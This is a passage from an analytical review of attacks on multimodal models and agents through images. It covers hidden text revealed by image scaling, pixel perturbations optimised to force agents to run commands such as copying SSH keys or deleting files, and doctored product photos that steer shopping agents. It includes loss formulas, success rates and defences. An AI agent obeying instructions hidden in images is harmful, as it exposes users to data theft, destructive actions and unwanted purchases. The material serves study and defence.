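. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . # . . . # . . . # .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . # . . . . .          # # #
. . . . . . . . . . . .   -->    . # .
. . . . . . . . . . . .          . # .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . # . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
```

The full image is a grey square with a few specks, and its average brightness has dropped only from 200 to 193. The small image is a black letter T.

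The trick depends on the scaling method and on how much the image is shrunk. Software that copied the first pixel of each block would produce a blank square. Software that averaged each block would give 187.5 where the T should be and 200 elsewhere, so the letter would be very faint. At a factor of four, the software copies one pixel in 16. When it halves a 2560 by 1440 screenshot, it copies one in four, so the attacker's changes are much harder to hide.

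Security researchers have worked on scaling attacks since 2017, at first to fool image classifiers. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) review this history in *Chameleon*. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues exploited the scaling routines in common software libraries to make pictures that appeared to show something else when shrunk, and used them to fool commercial cloud services. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the way scaling combines sampling with smoothing. If the smoothing covers too few pixels, a small fraction of the image determines the result.

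In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits reported, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, that it had used image scaling to hide instructions from users of Google's Gemini products. In the main demonstration, a user gave an innocent-looking picture to the Gemini command-line tool. The tool shrank the picture, and the model read an instruction the user had not seen and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links apps, and by default it approved every Zapier action without asking the user.

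Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (an AI agent product) and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The firm reports no success rates. It first had to work out each product's scaling method by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. For bicubic scaling, which computes each new pixel from 16 old ones, it picked a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels with the most weight in that calculation. In the shrunken version, the dark background turned red and the letters stayed black.

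Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If software must transform an image, the firm says it should show the user the version that the model receives. This preview helps someone who uploads a single file, but it is much less useful with an agent that takes a new screenshot every few seconds. The firm considers the strongest defence to be a general rule that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

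The command-line attack also had an advantage over an attack through a web page, because the user uploaded the image file directly and the attacker's pixels reached the scaling software in exactly the intended positions. On a web page, the browser has often already resized the picture, and the picture can be anywhere on the screen. In the example above, moving the picture one pixel to the right makes the T disappear.

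### How well do scaling attacks generalise?

Two studies measured the success rate of scaling attacks against current models, and their main results look far apart. Zeeshan and Satti claim 84.5% in their abstract. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, report 58.75% under extreme shrinking and about 6% under milder shrinking.

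| | Zeeshan and Satti | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Test set | 20 images, 100 trials per search method | 300 images |
| Original size | Around 4368 × 4368 | 512 × 512 |
| Feedback from the target model | Up to 50 rounds per attack | None |
| What counts as success | The injected prompt or the attacker's goal takes effect | The model reads the text in the shrunken image but not in the original |
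| Success rate | 87% or 91%, depending on search method | 58.75% at 64 × 64; 5.60% at 336 × 336 |

Much of the difference comes from feedback. Zeeshan and Satti's program sent an altered picture to Gemini, scored the reply, changed the picture and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. Zhao and colleagues finished all their images before testing them on any of the four target models. An attacker with paid access to a public model could also use feedback, but Zeeshan and Satti's method measures how often an attack eventually works on a model the attacker can practise on.

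The definitions of success also differ. Zhao and colleagues exclude any image whose text the model can already read at full size. Zeeshan and Satti describe no such check, and they count shifts in the model's classification, which don't require hidden text. The scoring rule can also have a large effect. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the same 70 images scored 61.4% when the judge accepted partial matches and 15.7% when it required exact ones.

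Zeeshan and Satti's study is also weak evidence for any particular success rate. The 84.5% figure appears only in the abstract, while the results give 87% and 91%. They report that the faster method averages 23.4 rounds, each of which needs a call to the model, but only 12.5 calls per trial. They call the changes imperceptible but did not test this with human viewers, and the average distortion they report works out to 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255, more than twice the usual limit of 8.

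Zhao and colleagues trained an image generator to work the words into the broad light and dark areas of a busy scene, such as foliage or woven cloth. Shrinking the picture removes the fine texture and leaves the words. Unlike with the pixel-copying trick, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which pixels the software will copy, because the words are in the coarse structure. For the same reason, blurring or compressing the image doesn't help the defender. In the defence tests, the attack worked on 68% of images with no defence and on 67% to 69% after these and similar treatments.

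The attack succeeds much less often as the shrunken image gets larger. Average success fell from 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels to 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. A screen-reading agent that halves its screenshots shrinks them by a smaller factor than going from 512 to 224 pixels, so the rates near 6% are the relevant ones. Some of those successes may come from a model reading the same text on one attempt and missing it on another.

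For the text to stay hidden, the shrinking must also happen after the user sees the image. If a shop's page displays a large product photo as a 64-pixel thumbnail, the words become visible to the shopper as well as the agent. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the text is invisible to people at full size, because they tested the original image only on models.

Two agents were also tested on web pages containing the images. The Gemini 3 Flash agent noticed the hidden text in 67.7% of runs, compared with 37.3% in the baseline condition, and the GPT-4o agent in 30.3%, compared with 12.7%. But the Gemini agent acted on the text in only 4.0% of runs and the GPT-4o agent in 3.7%, against baselines of 2.3% and 1.7%. Over 300 cases, that is five more runs than the baseline for Gemini and six more for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance.

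Zhao and colleagues' defence, ScaleGuard, compares the model's reading of the full-size image with its readings of nine shrunken copies, so each check takes ten readings. It rejects the image if the copies consistently contain text that the original does not. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the researchers retrained the attack to evade ScaleGuard, it succeeded 42.5% of the time without the defence and 15.0% with it, though the retraining used only eight examples and one round. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but with so few images the true false alarm rate could be as high as 4%. At that rate, an agent that checked one image at each step of a 30-step task would hit a false alarm on about 70% of tasks.

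## How does a perturbed image make an agent carry out a chosen command?

An attacker optimises the image's pixels until a command written in advance becomes the model's most probable response. Unlike hidden text, this attack doesn't require the model to read words in the image and obey them. The main practical limit is that the attacker usually needs the weights of the model that the agent uses.

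### The optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\,s}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid p,\; s \oplus_R \delta)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $y$ is the exact output the attacker wants, written in the format the agent's parser accepts.
- $p$ is all the text the model receives: the user's request, the system prompt and the record of earlier steps.
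- $s \oplus_R \delta$ is the screenshot $s$ with the perturbation added inside the region $R$, the one patch of the screen that the attacker controls.
- $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, produces $y$ from those inputs. Taking the negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss.
- $\mathbb{E}_{p,\,s}$ is an average over the requests and screen layouts the attacker considers plausible.
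- $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long command is therefore unlikely to be reproduced in full unless each token is almost certain. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) kept optimising the image until every token of the command had a probability above 99%. For a 33-token command, a model that samples its tokens at random then has at least a 72% chance (0.99³³) of reproducing the whole command. At 90% per token, the chance would be about 3%.

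As in WebMirage's objective, averaging over different inputs makes up for what the attacker can't know in advance. If the attacker optimises for one request and one screenshot, PGD finds pixel changes that work in combination with everything else the model received, down to the position of the icons. When Aichberger and colleagues did this, their patches always worked on the original pair and often worked with a different request, but failed in every attempt once the rest of the screen changed. They then optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, sampling eight combinations for each update. The new patches worked on 12 further requests and 12 further screenshots. Making them took 20,000 to 28,000 update steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for the single-pair versions.

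### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues call these images malicious image patches. They tested them on Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. In one setting, the patch was a 1000 by 1000 pixel square in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and filled about a seventh of the screenshot. In the other, it was the picture in a post on Bluesky, a social network. The wallpaper attack requires the user to install the attacker's image, while the post only has to appear on the screen when an agent is viewing the site.

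The agent used an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama 3.2 family. It wrote its actions as Python code, which the software ran directly, so a single response could contain an entire attack. One target command, 33 tokens long, made the computer run out of memory. The other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. Aichberger and colleagues chose the second partly because visiting such a site could get someone fired.

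A screen parser sat between the screenshot and the model. It finds buttons, icons and text, draws a numbered box around each, and passes the model a written list of them. PGD needs to trace how changing a pixel affects the output, which it can't do through the parser. The researchers therefore ran the parser once, kept its boxes and list fixed, and optimised the pixels of the annotated screenshot. This works only if the finished patch doesn't alter the parser's results, so they placed the patch where the parser had drawn no boxes and checked regularly that none had appeared. They also had a procedure for backing out if one did, but never needed it. They replaced the step that shrinks the screenshot with a version that gradients can flow through, and rounded the pixels to whole numbers so that the patch could be saved as an ordinary image.

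The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model, always picking its most probable next token, wrote the target command exactly. Where results differed between the two commands, the table shows both.

| Patch optimised for | Tested on | Wallpaper | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100 | 100 |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 78, 91 | 57, 100 |
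| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100 | 100 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | The same, with a different screen parser | 40, 59 | 62, 98 |

When the model sampled tokens at random, the averaged patches still succeeded 75% to 90% of the time on new requests and screens.

These tests took place at the first step of a task. In a harder test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on Bluesky, and the agent took up to ten steps to open a browser and find the site before the researchers put the patch into the screenshot. On feeds that they had not used for optimisation, the agent produced the memory command in 67% of attempts and the website command in 42%. A likely reason for the drop is the record of earlier steps, which the optimisation had not covered.

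The new screens were also fairly similar to the old ones. The icons moved around the wallpaper patch but never covered it, and the hostile post always came first in the feed, with different posts below it. The researchers used only one wallpaper and one post. The perturbation budget of 25/255 was three times the common limit, although on the wallpaper they faded the perturbation towards the edges, reducing the average to about 3/255. Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that a patch could spread between users by making agents repost it, but they did not build such a worm.

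The patches failed on a model they were not optimized for. The researchers optimized one patch for about 74,000 steps to work on three Llama 3.2 models, and it succeeded in at least 91% of attempts on each. They then tried it on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model as it was before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The patch never succeeded on that model at any randomness setting, even though the instruction-trained version was among the original three.

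### When the attacker owns the page

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack now better known as WebInject. The attacker runs a website or has broken into one, and can change its source code. They perturb the whole visible page instead of one picture.

A site owner controls the pixel values that the browser draws, but according to Wang and colleagues the values in a screenshot are slightly different. The computer first adjusts the colours for the monitor, using an ICC profile, a file that describes how the monitor displays colour. The same page can therefore produce different screenshots on different monitors. The perturbation is so small that even these small differences can disrupt it. When the researchers optimised a perturbation on the screenshot and added it directly to the page's pixels, it never worked on any of the five models they attacked.

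Gradients can't flow through the colour adjustment either, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it. They generated 16,240 pairs of page pixels and resulting screenshots, using random perturbations, and trained the network to predict the second from the first. PGD then ran through this network, a smooth version of the resizing step and the model. The attacker doesn't need to own the monitor, because manufacturers' profiles are often public. The loss sums over three things the attacker can't know in advance:

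$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{p}\sum_{d}\sum_{H} -\log P_\theta\big(y \mid p,\; r(N_d(I_d+\delta)),\; H\big)$$

Here $p$ is the user's request, $d$ the monitor and $H$ the agent's earlier actions, for which the researchers substituted random ones. $I_d$ is the page as drawn for that monitor, $N_d$ the network that imitates the colour adjustment, and $r$ the resizing. Because monitors differ in size, they confined the perturbation to the area that all of them display. The finished page shows the altered pixels beneath the real buttons, which are transparent but still work for a human visitor.

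Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 712 web pages, including 212 copies of real ones, using five open models of roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. The target action was usually a click at a randomly chosen point. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the models produced the exact target action 96.3% to 97.5% of the time. Visible pop-ups prompting the same click succeeded 2.5% to 34.5% of the time.

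The gap is partly because WebInject uses the model's weights and the pop-ups do not. Each perturbation was also specific to one page, request and action. Rewording the request lowered the success rate only slightly (from 98.8% to 95.7% in one set of pages), but Aichberger's test was much harder because the user asked for something else entirely. Success again meant that the model wrote the action, and nobody checked what that action did on a live site. The researchers note that an attacker probably couldn't change the code of a site as well protected as Amazon.

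It's also unclear how much the colour adjustment matters in practice. Many agents work in a virtual machine or a browser with no physical monitor attached, where the adjustment may be trivial. For those agents, the adjustment is probably a smaller obstacle than the simpler attack's complete failure suggests.

### From the model's output to the machine

Aichberger's and Wang's experiments stop at the model's output, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the full attack in *AgentHijack*. They placed a perturbed 700-by-500-pixel image on two kinds of web page, a GitHub project page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog, and asked agents to do small tasks while visiting them. The image was meant to make the agent open a terminal and type a harmful command.

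The 15 commands included copying the user's private SSH key (a login credential) into a folder, adding an unauthorised shortcut to the terminal's settings, deleting a directory of course notes and stopping a VPN service. Combining them with two pages and four user tasks gave 120 cases, which the researchers ran once on each of five open models, for a total of 600 runs. They optimised every patch on the model it would attack.

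Liu and colleagues report three success rates:

- T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's full command. It came to 84.5% (507 cases).
- TAPR is the share in which the agent's parser recognises the attacker's action, such as opening a terminal and typing the command in the syntax that the agent uses. It came to 47.0% (282 cases).
- E2E-ASR is the share in which a script that inspects the virtual machine afterwards finds the intended change, for example a copied key or a stopped service. It came to 20.3% (122 cases).

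The overall figures hide large differences between the models.

| Model | In the output (%) | Parsed as an action (%) | Effect on the machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 attacks that changed the machine. The rate across the other four models was 11.5%. UI-TARS looks the most vulnerable by the first measure but is the safest by the last.

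The attack fails if the agent's output doesn't give the parser a usable command. Aguvis often wrapped the command in explanation or produced broken fragments, and in other cases the agent just clicked somewhere. The web page also causes losses, because the browser's rendering, cropping and compression alter the pixels the attacker prepared. Some of the first drop is probably due to the page rather than the parser. Liu and colleagues describe T-ASR in one place as an offline measure, taken on prepared screenshots, and in another as a result of the online runs. If it is the offline figure, the command appeared less than 84.5% of the time once the agent was browsing.

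A parsed action can still fail on the machine. The agent may type into the wrong window, enter an incomplete command, perform steps in the wrong order or lack the necessary permission. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Aichberger's agent had fewer chances to fail in these ways because it could carry out the whole attack from one block of code, whereas terminal attacks on agents that use the keyboard and mouse need several successful actions in a row.

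In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would not have noticed the attack.

The 20.3% figure doesn't estimate real-world risk, which could be lower or higher. All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the attack had less to change. For the theft commands, success meant that a copy of the file was in a folder on the same machine, and the attacker would still have had to get it out. The perturbation budget was also large, at 32/255. On the other hand, the researchers didn't account for the web page's rendering when they optimised the patches, and a more careful attacker could average over it, as WebInject does for monitors.

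Position was the most severe constraint. With the patch exactly where the researchers had optimised it, the model wrote the target command in 11 of 12 trials. When they moved the patch to eight nearby positions and ran 12 trials at each, the attack failed in all 96. A different window size or a new banner at the top of a page would be enough to move a picture. WebMirage's objective averages over the positions an item can take, so this weakness isn't inherent in perturbed images, but an attacker who leaves position out of the average has to know where the picture will appear.

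### Do the images work on other models?

The attackers in all three experiments had the target model's weights, and neither Wang's nor Liu's group tested a closed commercial model. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to optimise over several models at once, which is the usual way to make an attack transfer. The best direct evidence on transfer to closed models is therefore Dai and colleagues' test on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which images optimised on an open model did little or no better than plain written text.

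Researchers had met the same problem earlier with jailbreaks, which make a model answer harmful requests. Image jailbreaks are made in the same way, by choosing an output and adjusting the image until the model is likely to write it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 40 open models. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost never any other. Optimising on eight models at once produced an image that worked on all eight and on no others. Images were no more likely to transfer to a model that shared a vision component or a language model with the one they were made for.

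Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between near-copies. An image made for one model raised the harmfulness score of three versions trained on extra data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the original model. When they continued training a model from one pass through its data to three, an image made for the earlier version scored about 40%, not far above the 30% of an unoptimised image. An attacker with eight models very similar to the target could achieve nearly the full effect on it. They say that they failed to find transferable images, not that none exist.

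Why is this so hard, when doctored images often transfer between ordinary image classifiers? In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that transfer depends on where the attack acts. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input $x$ and $w$ is a set of weights. A second network represents $x$ as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and has weights $Q^{T}w$. The $Q$s cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. But the same change $\delta$ to each network's internal representation shifts the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which generally differ.

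If $Q$ is a random rotation, the second shift averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the best possible first shift, where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the second shift is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

The argument applies to pictures only if a picture acts more like a change to the representation than like an input. Gupta and colleagues think it does in models built by attaching a vision component to a finished language model, because the language part receives the picture as internal values, not as words. In their tests, text strings optimised on two such models jailbroke some of 14 other models up to 100% of the time and had no effect on others. Real models are not random rotations of each other, so the 1.2% illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast. If their account is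 right, images should transfer between models whose representations are aligned, which fits the results on near-copies.

It also fits the success of misrecognition attacks. Attacks optimised on public models such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, transfer well to closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Such images can also be robust enough that a screenshot of one misleads reverse image search, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

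But these attacks count as successful when the model's response is close enough in meaning to what the attacker wanted, whereas a parser needs exact text. Success rates fall quickly as the required similarity rises. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, the best attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), many of the rates approach zero at the strictest thresholds. Models trained on similar pictures and captions probably represent a dog in similar ways, but nothing makes the same pixels produce a particular line of code in different models.

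Attacks that try to disrupt closed models without choosing their output partly succeed. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes images that made commercial models hallucinate objects or switch language without being asked. These errors could stop an agent from finishing its task, but they wouldn't make it run a command the attacker chose. Perturbations small enough to be invisible, at a budget of 0.01, did not transfer at all.

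For now, command-forcing images are mainly a threat to agents built on open-weight models. Developers who fine-tune such a model on their own data may get some protection, but it is hard to say how much. Aichberger's patch failed completely on a model closely related to one it was made for, while Han and colleagues' images usually worked on closely related models. This may be because Aichberger's patch had to make the model produce a whole program word for word, while Han's images only had to influence its choice among a few listed items.

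## Can a seller's photo decide what a shopping agent buys?

A doctored product photo can usually decide what a shopping agent buys if the seller has the weights of the agent's model. For agents built on closed commercial models, there are some striking demonstrations, but the few measured effects are mostly small or come from simplified tests.

### Why the choice is easy to sway

A seller's photo only has to change which item a shopping agent picks, because the agent is already going to buy something. This is much easier than making an agent run a command, which requires the image to produce that command almost word for word. The seller controls the photo, so the attack needs no break-in. Every item on the results page is a legitimate purchase, so choosing the seller's item looks normal to the user and to any software that checks for harmful actions. The photo also contains no instruction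 for a filter to find.

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, because the agent might have picked the seller's product anyway. An agent choosing at random would pick it 20% of the time among five products and 12.5% of the time among eight.

Real agents don't choose at random, even when nobody is attacking them. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, put three models in a mock shop that displayed eight Amazon products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and labels at random, and fitted a standard model of choice in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$:

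$$P(\text{product } j \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Price, rating, labels and position each raise or lower a product's score. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 and being in the first column added 1.122, while the other columns hardly differed. Among eight identical products, it would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the top row but preferred the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products towards the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The position effect persisted when the models received a plain list of products with no pictures, so it doesn't come from reading the screen. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version, the model's preference changed from the bottom row to the top.

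The models also made simple mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time. A seller can also gain without changing the photo. After an AI tool rewrote a product's description, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model.

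### Borrowing the look of a better product

One way to attack the choice is misrecognition, with a more desirable product as the thing the model sees. An image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives pictures of similar things similar embeddings. The attacker picks a picture of something desirable, $x_{\text{target}}$, and alters the product photo $x_{\text{photo}}$ until the encoders give the two similar embeddings:

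$$\max_{x}\;\sum_{f \in E}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{subject to } \|x-x_{\text{photo}}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is a set of public encoders from the CLIP family, and sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. As with other misrecognition attacks, the attacker doesn't need the target model's weights.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers at ETH Zurich tested this on unmodified commercial models. They showed ChatGPT and other models a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. All of them recommended the Casio. When the researchers altered the cheap watch's photo to match the embedding of a $10,000 Rolex, all the models recommended the cheap watch. In another test, they replaced one photo in a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" with a picture of a candy watch, altered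 to match an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended the candy and described it as "more premium".

The researchers chose the products in these demonstrations by hand and report no success rate for shopping. Atlas looked at a screenshot they supplied and didn't buy anything. Their closest measurement concerns faces. They altered photos of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the others, which gave 90 images. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. The lower figures are the better guide to shopping, because a seller who wants a cheap watch to pass for a Rolex needs the model to mistake it for something specific, although any expensive watch would probably do.

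The attack is harder when the photo contains text, because current models read well. With medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255, and the models often mentioned the real product anyway. This seriously limits attacks on goods whose photos show a brand name or packaging. The model's explanation can also expose the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes whose photo had been altered to match Nike Air Jordans, it called them Air Jordans. A user who reads the explanation could notice, but a user who has told the agent to buy probably won't read it.

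The researchers also made most of the models less likely to choose an Apple Watch by altering its photo to match a candy watch, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. An ordinary seller couldn't do this, because it requires changing a rival's photo.

### Measured rates without the model's weights

Controlled tests have found much weaker effects from photos than the watch demonstrations suggest. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025), which is unrelated to the TRAP benchmark for web agents, also works with embeddings, but it replaces the photo instead of adding noise to it. It moves the photo's embedding towards phrases such as "premium quality", and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a new picture from the result. Other terms in the objective keep the new picture close to the old one. In the tests, the model had to choose the most desirable of several everyday photographs from COCO,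 a standard image collection. The abstract reports 100% success on open models including LLaVA-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1.

That figure is hard to interpret. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does have the rival images. The attacker repeatedly asks the target model to choose among the images and keeps the altered version that the model picks most often. The search stops once the model picks the altered image at least as often as chance would predict, which is 1/n of the time for n images. If the same threshold defines success, a 100% success rate would mean only that the model picked each altered image at least that often.

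Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, re-tested TRAP in a mock clothes shop with five products. Agents chose the altered product 17.6% of the time, slightly less than the 20.7% for ordinary photos, because the generated pictures often looked unnatural. They also re-tested a 2024 attack that pushes a photo's embedding towards a phrase describing the attacker's goal. With that attack, agents chose the altered product 19.7% of the time, which was also no better than with an ordinary photo.

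*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS), an attack in which the seller changes the text as well as the photo. GPT-4.1 rewrites the product description in small steps, checking which item the target agent picks as it goes. It also suggests concepts to add to the photo, and the attack shifts the photo towards them using 19 CLIP-type encoders and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of 100 shopping trials in which the agent chose the attacker's item from among eight. "Boasting" is an earlier attack that only adds superlatives to the description.

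| Model | Boasting | CPS, text only | CPS, text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 28 | 33 | 41 |
| Pixtral Large | 17 | 17 | 21 |

Most of the effect comes from the text. Adding the photo raised the rate by one to eight points, and with 100 trials, any one of these gains could be chance. The photo also added zero to six points in a parallel test on film posters, so it probably helps a little. Boasting did almost as well as CPS on GPT-4.1 but is easy to spot. When Jiang and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 detector that one of the eight items was manipulated, it found the boastful one at least 97% of the time and the CPS one 26% of the time.

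Altering a product's photo while leaving the text unchanged raised how often GPT-4.1 chose the product from 11.8% to 18.8%, and how often Qwen did from 6.5% to 25.3%. The attacker added to the photo a concept that buyers often search for, such as marble for a table. The same technique made GPT-4o mistake one object for another 65.8% of the time, so changing what a model calls an object appears easier than changing which product it buys.

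This may explain why the watches worked so well. A Rolex differs from a $50 watch in ways that matter to almost any buyer, and the model had only two or three pictures to compare. On a full results page, the model also weighs prices, ratings and titles against the photo, and a vague concept such as "best choice" has little visual content for it to recognize. The Atlas test shows that the trick can work on a thumbnail, but it is a single case.

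### Drawing the model's attention to one photo

With the model's weights, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the agent finds attractive. Seip and Hein's own attack, Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration (PRAC), acts on attention scores, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next word the model writes. The attack alters the photo so that the model draws on it and largely ignores the rest of the screen:

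$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\text{attention on the seller's photo}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}}\right]\quad\text{subject to } \|x-x_{\text{photo}}\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

The average covers all five grid positions and random rival products. The calculation includes only the output words that depend most on the screenshot, and only the parts of the model that are actively processing it. The objective doesn't specify where to click, which suits a seller because the right coordinates depend on where the shop puts the photo.

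Seip and Hein tested four small open models, each starting with a blank browser and navigating to the shop. PRAC raised the rate at which they chose the attacker's product from 20.7% to 83.7%. A choice counted if the model's output named the product or gave coordinates inside its box. Optimising the photo to make the model write out its reasoning for choosing the product, which is closer to the command-forcing attacks, achieved a rate of 61.1%. Printing "Choose this product" on the photo achieved only 35.5%.

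The 20.7% baseline is an average over very different products, since the models chose some consistently and others hardly ever. It also hides position bias, such as Kimi-VL's preference for the first position in the grid. A model that always took the first product would still score 20%, because the researchers put the attacker's photo in each position equally often. PRAC overcame this bias and raised Kimi-VL's rate to more than 96%, whereas the printed instruction barely changed it.

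The attack was less reliable on a mock accommodation site with eight listings, where the photos took up less of the screen and the listings gave more information. The average rose from 11.2% to 50.5%, but results for individual models ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

PRAC images usually also worked on models that other developers had fine-tuned from the attacked one. Success rates on three such versions were within three percentage points of those on the originals. A fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, was much less vulnerable, at 35.0% to 57.8% depending on the prompt. A single image optimised for three models worked on all of them, though its success rates were 5 to 24 points lower than those of images made for each model. On GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, success rates stayed within a few points of the baseline.

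### Getting past a price limit

In these tests, the user had no strong reason to prefer one item, so the attack redirected a choice among acceptable products. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether a photo can also make an agent break an explicit instruction to buy the cheapest item. Each of its 200 scenarios, modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, offers one expensive product and one cheap one.

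The PriceBlind attack optimises the expensive product's photo with a two-part loss. One part makes the model output the coordinates of the expensive product. The other pulls the photo's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap items, so that the photo conflicts less with the user's request. The watch attack moved a cheap product's embedding towards a luxury one, so which look helps the seller depends on what the user asked for. Alone, the two parts of PriceBlind's loss succeeded 45% and 39% of the time on a phone agent called Mobile-Agent-v2. Together they succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 4% without an attack. On a second agent, AppAgent, they succeeded 79% of the time.

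Qian and Kang propose that the altered image draws attention away from the price. In the attacked model, the share of attention on the price text fell from 28% to 11%, while the image's share rose from 32% to 58%. They acknowledge that this fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the shift causes the error.

With images optimised on two open models at once, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the expensive item in 41%, 39% and 35% of cases, compared with 2% for each without an attack. These rates are the highest reported for a noise-only photo attack on closed models in a shopping test, but they could come from confusion alone. With two products, an agent that lost track of the prices and guessed would choose the expensive one half the time. The 82% and 79% rates do indicate steering. The models are also from 2024, and each made a single choice from a single screenshot.

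The attacker also knew the page layout and where the target would appear. Qian and Kang note that a merchant uploading a photo would know less than this, and that a changing page could lower the success rate.

### Why reordering defeats most attacks

A product's candidate number changes with the order of the listings, so a photo optimised to make the agent output "click 3" makes it select whichever product is third at the time.

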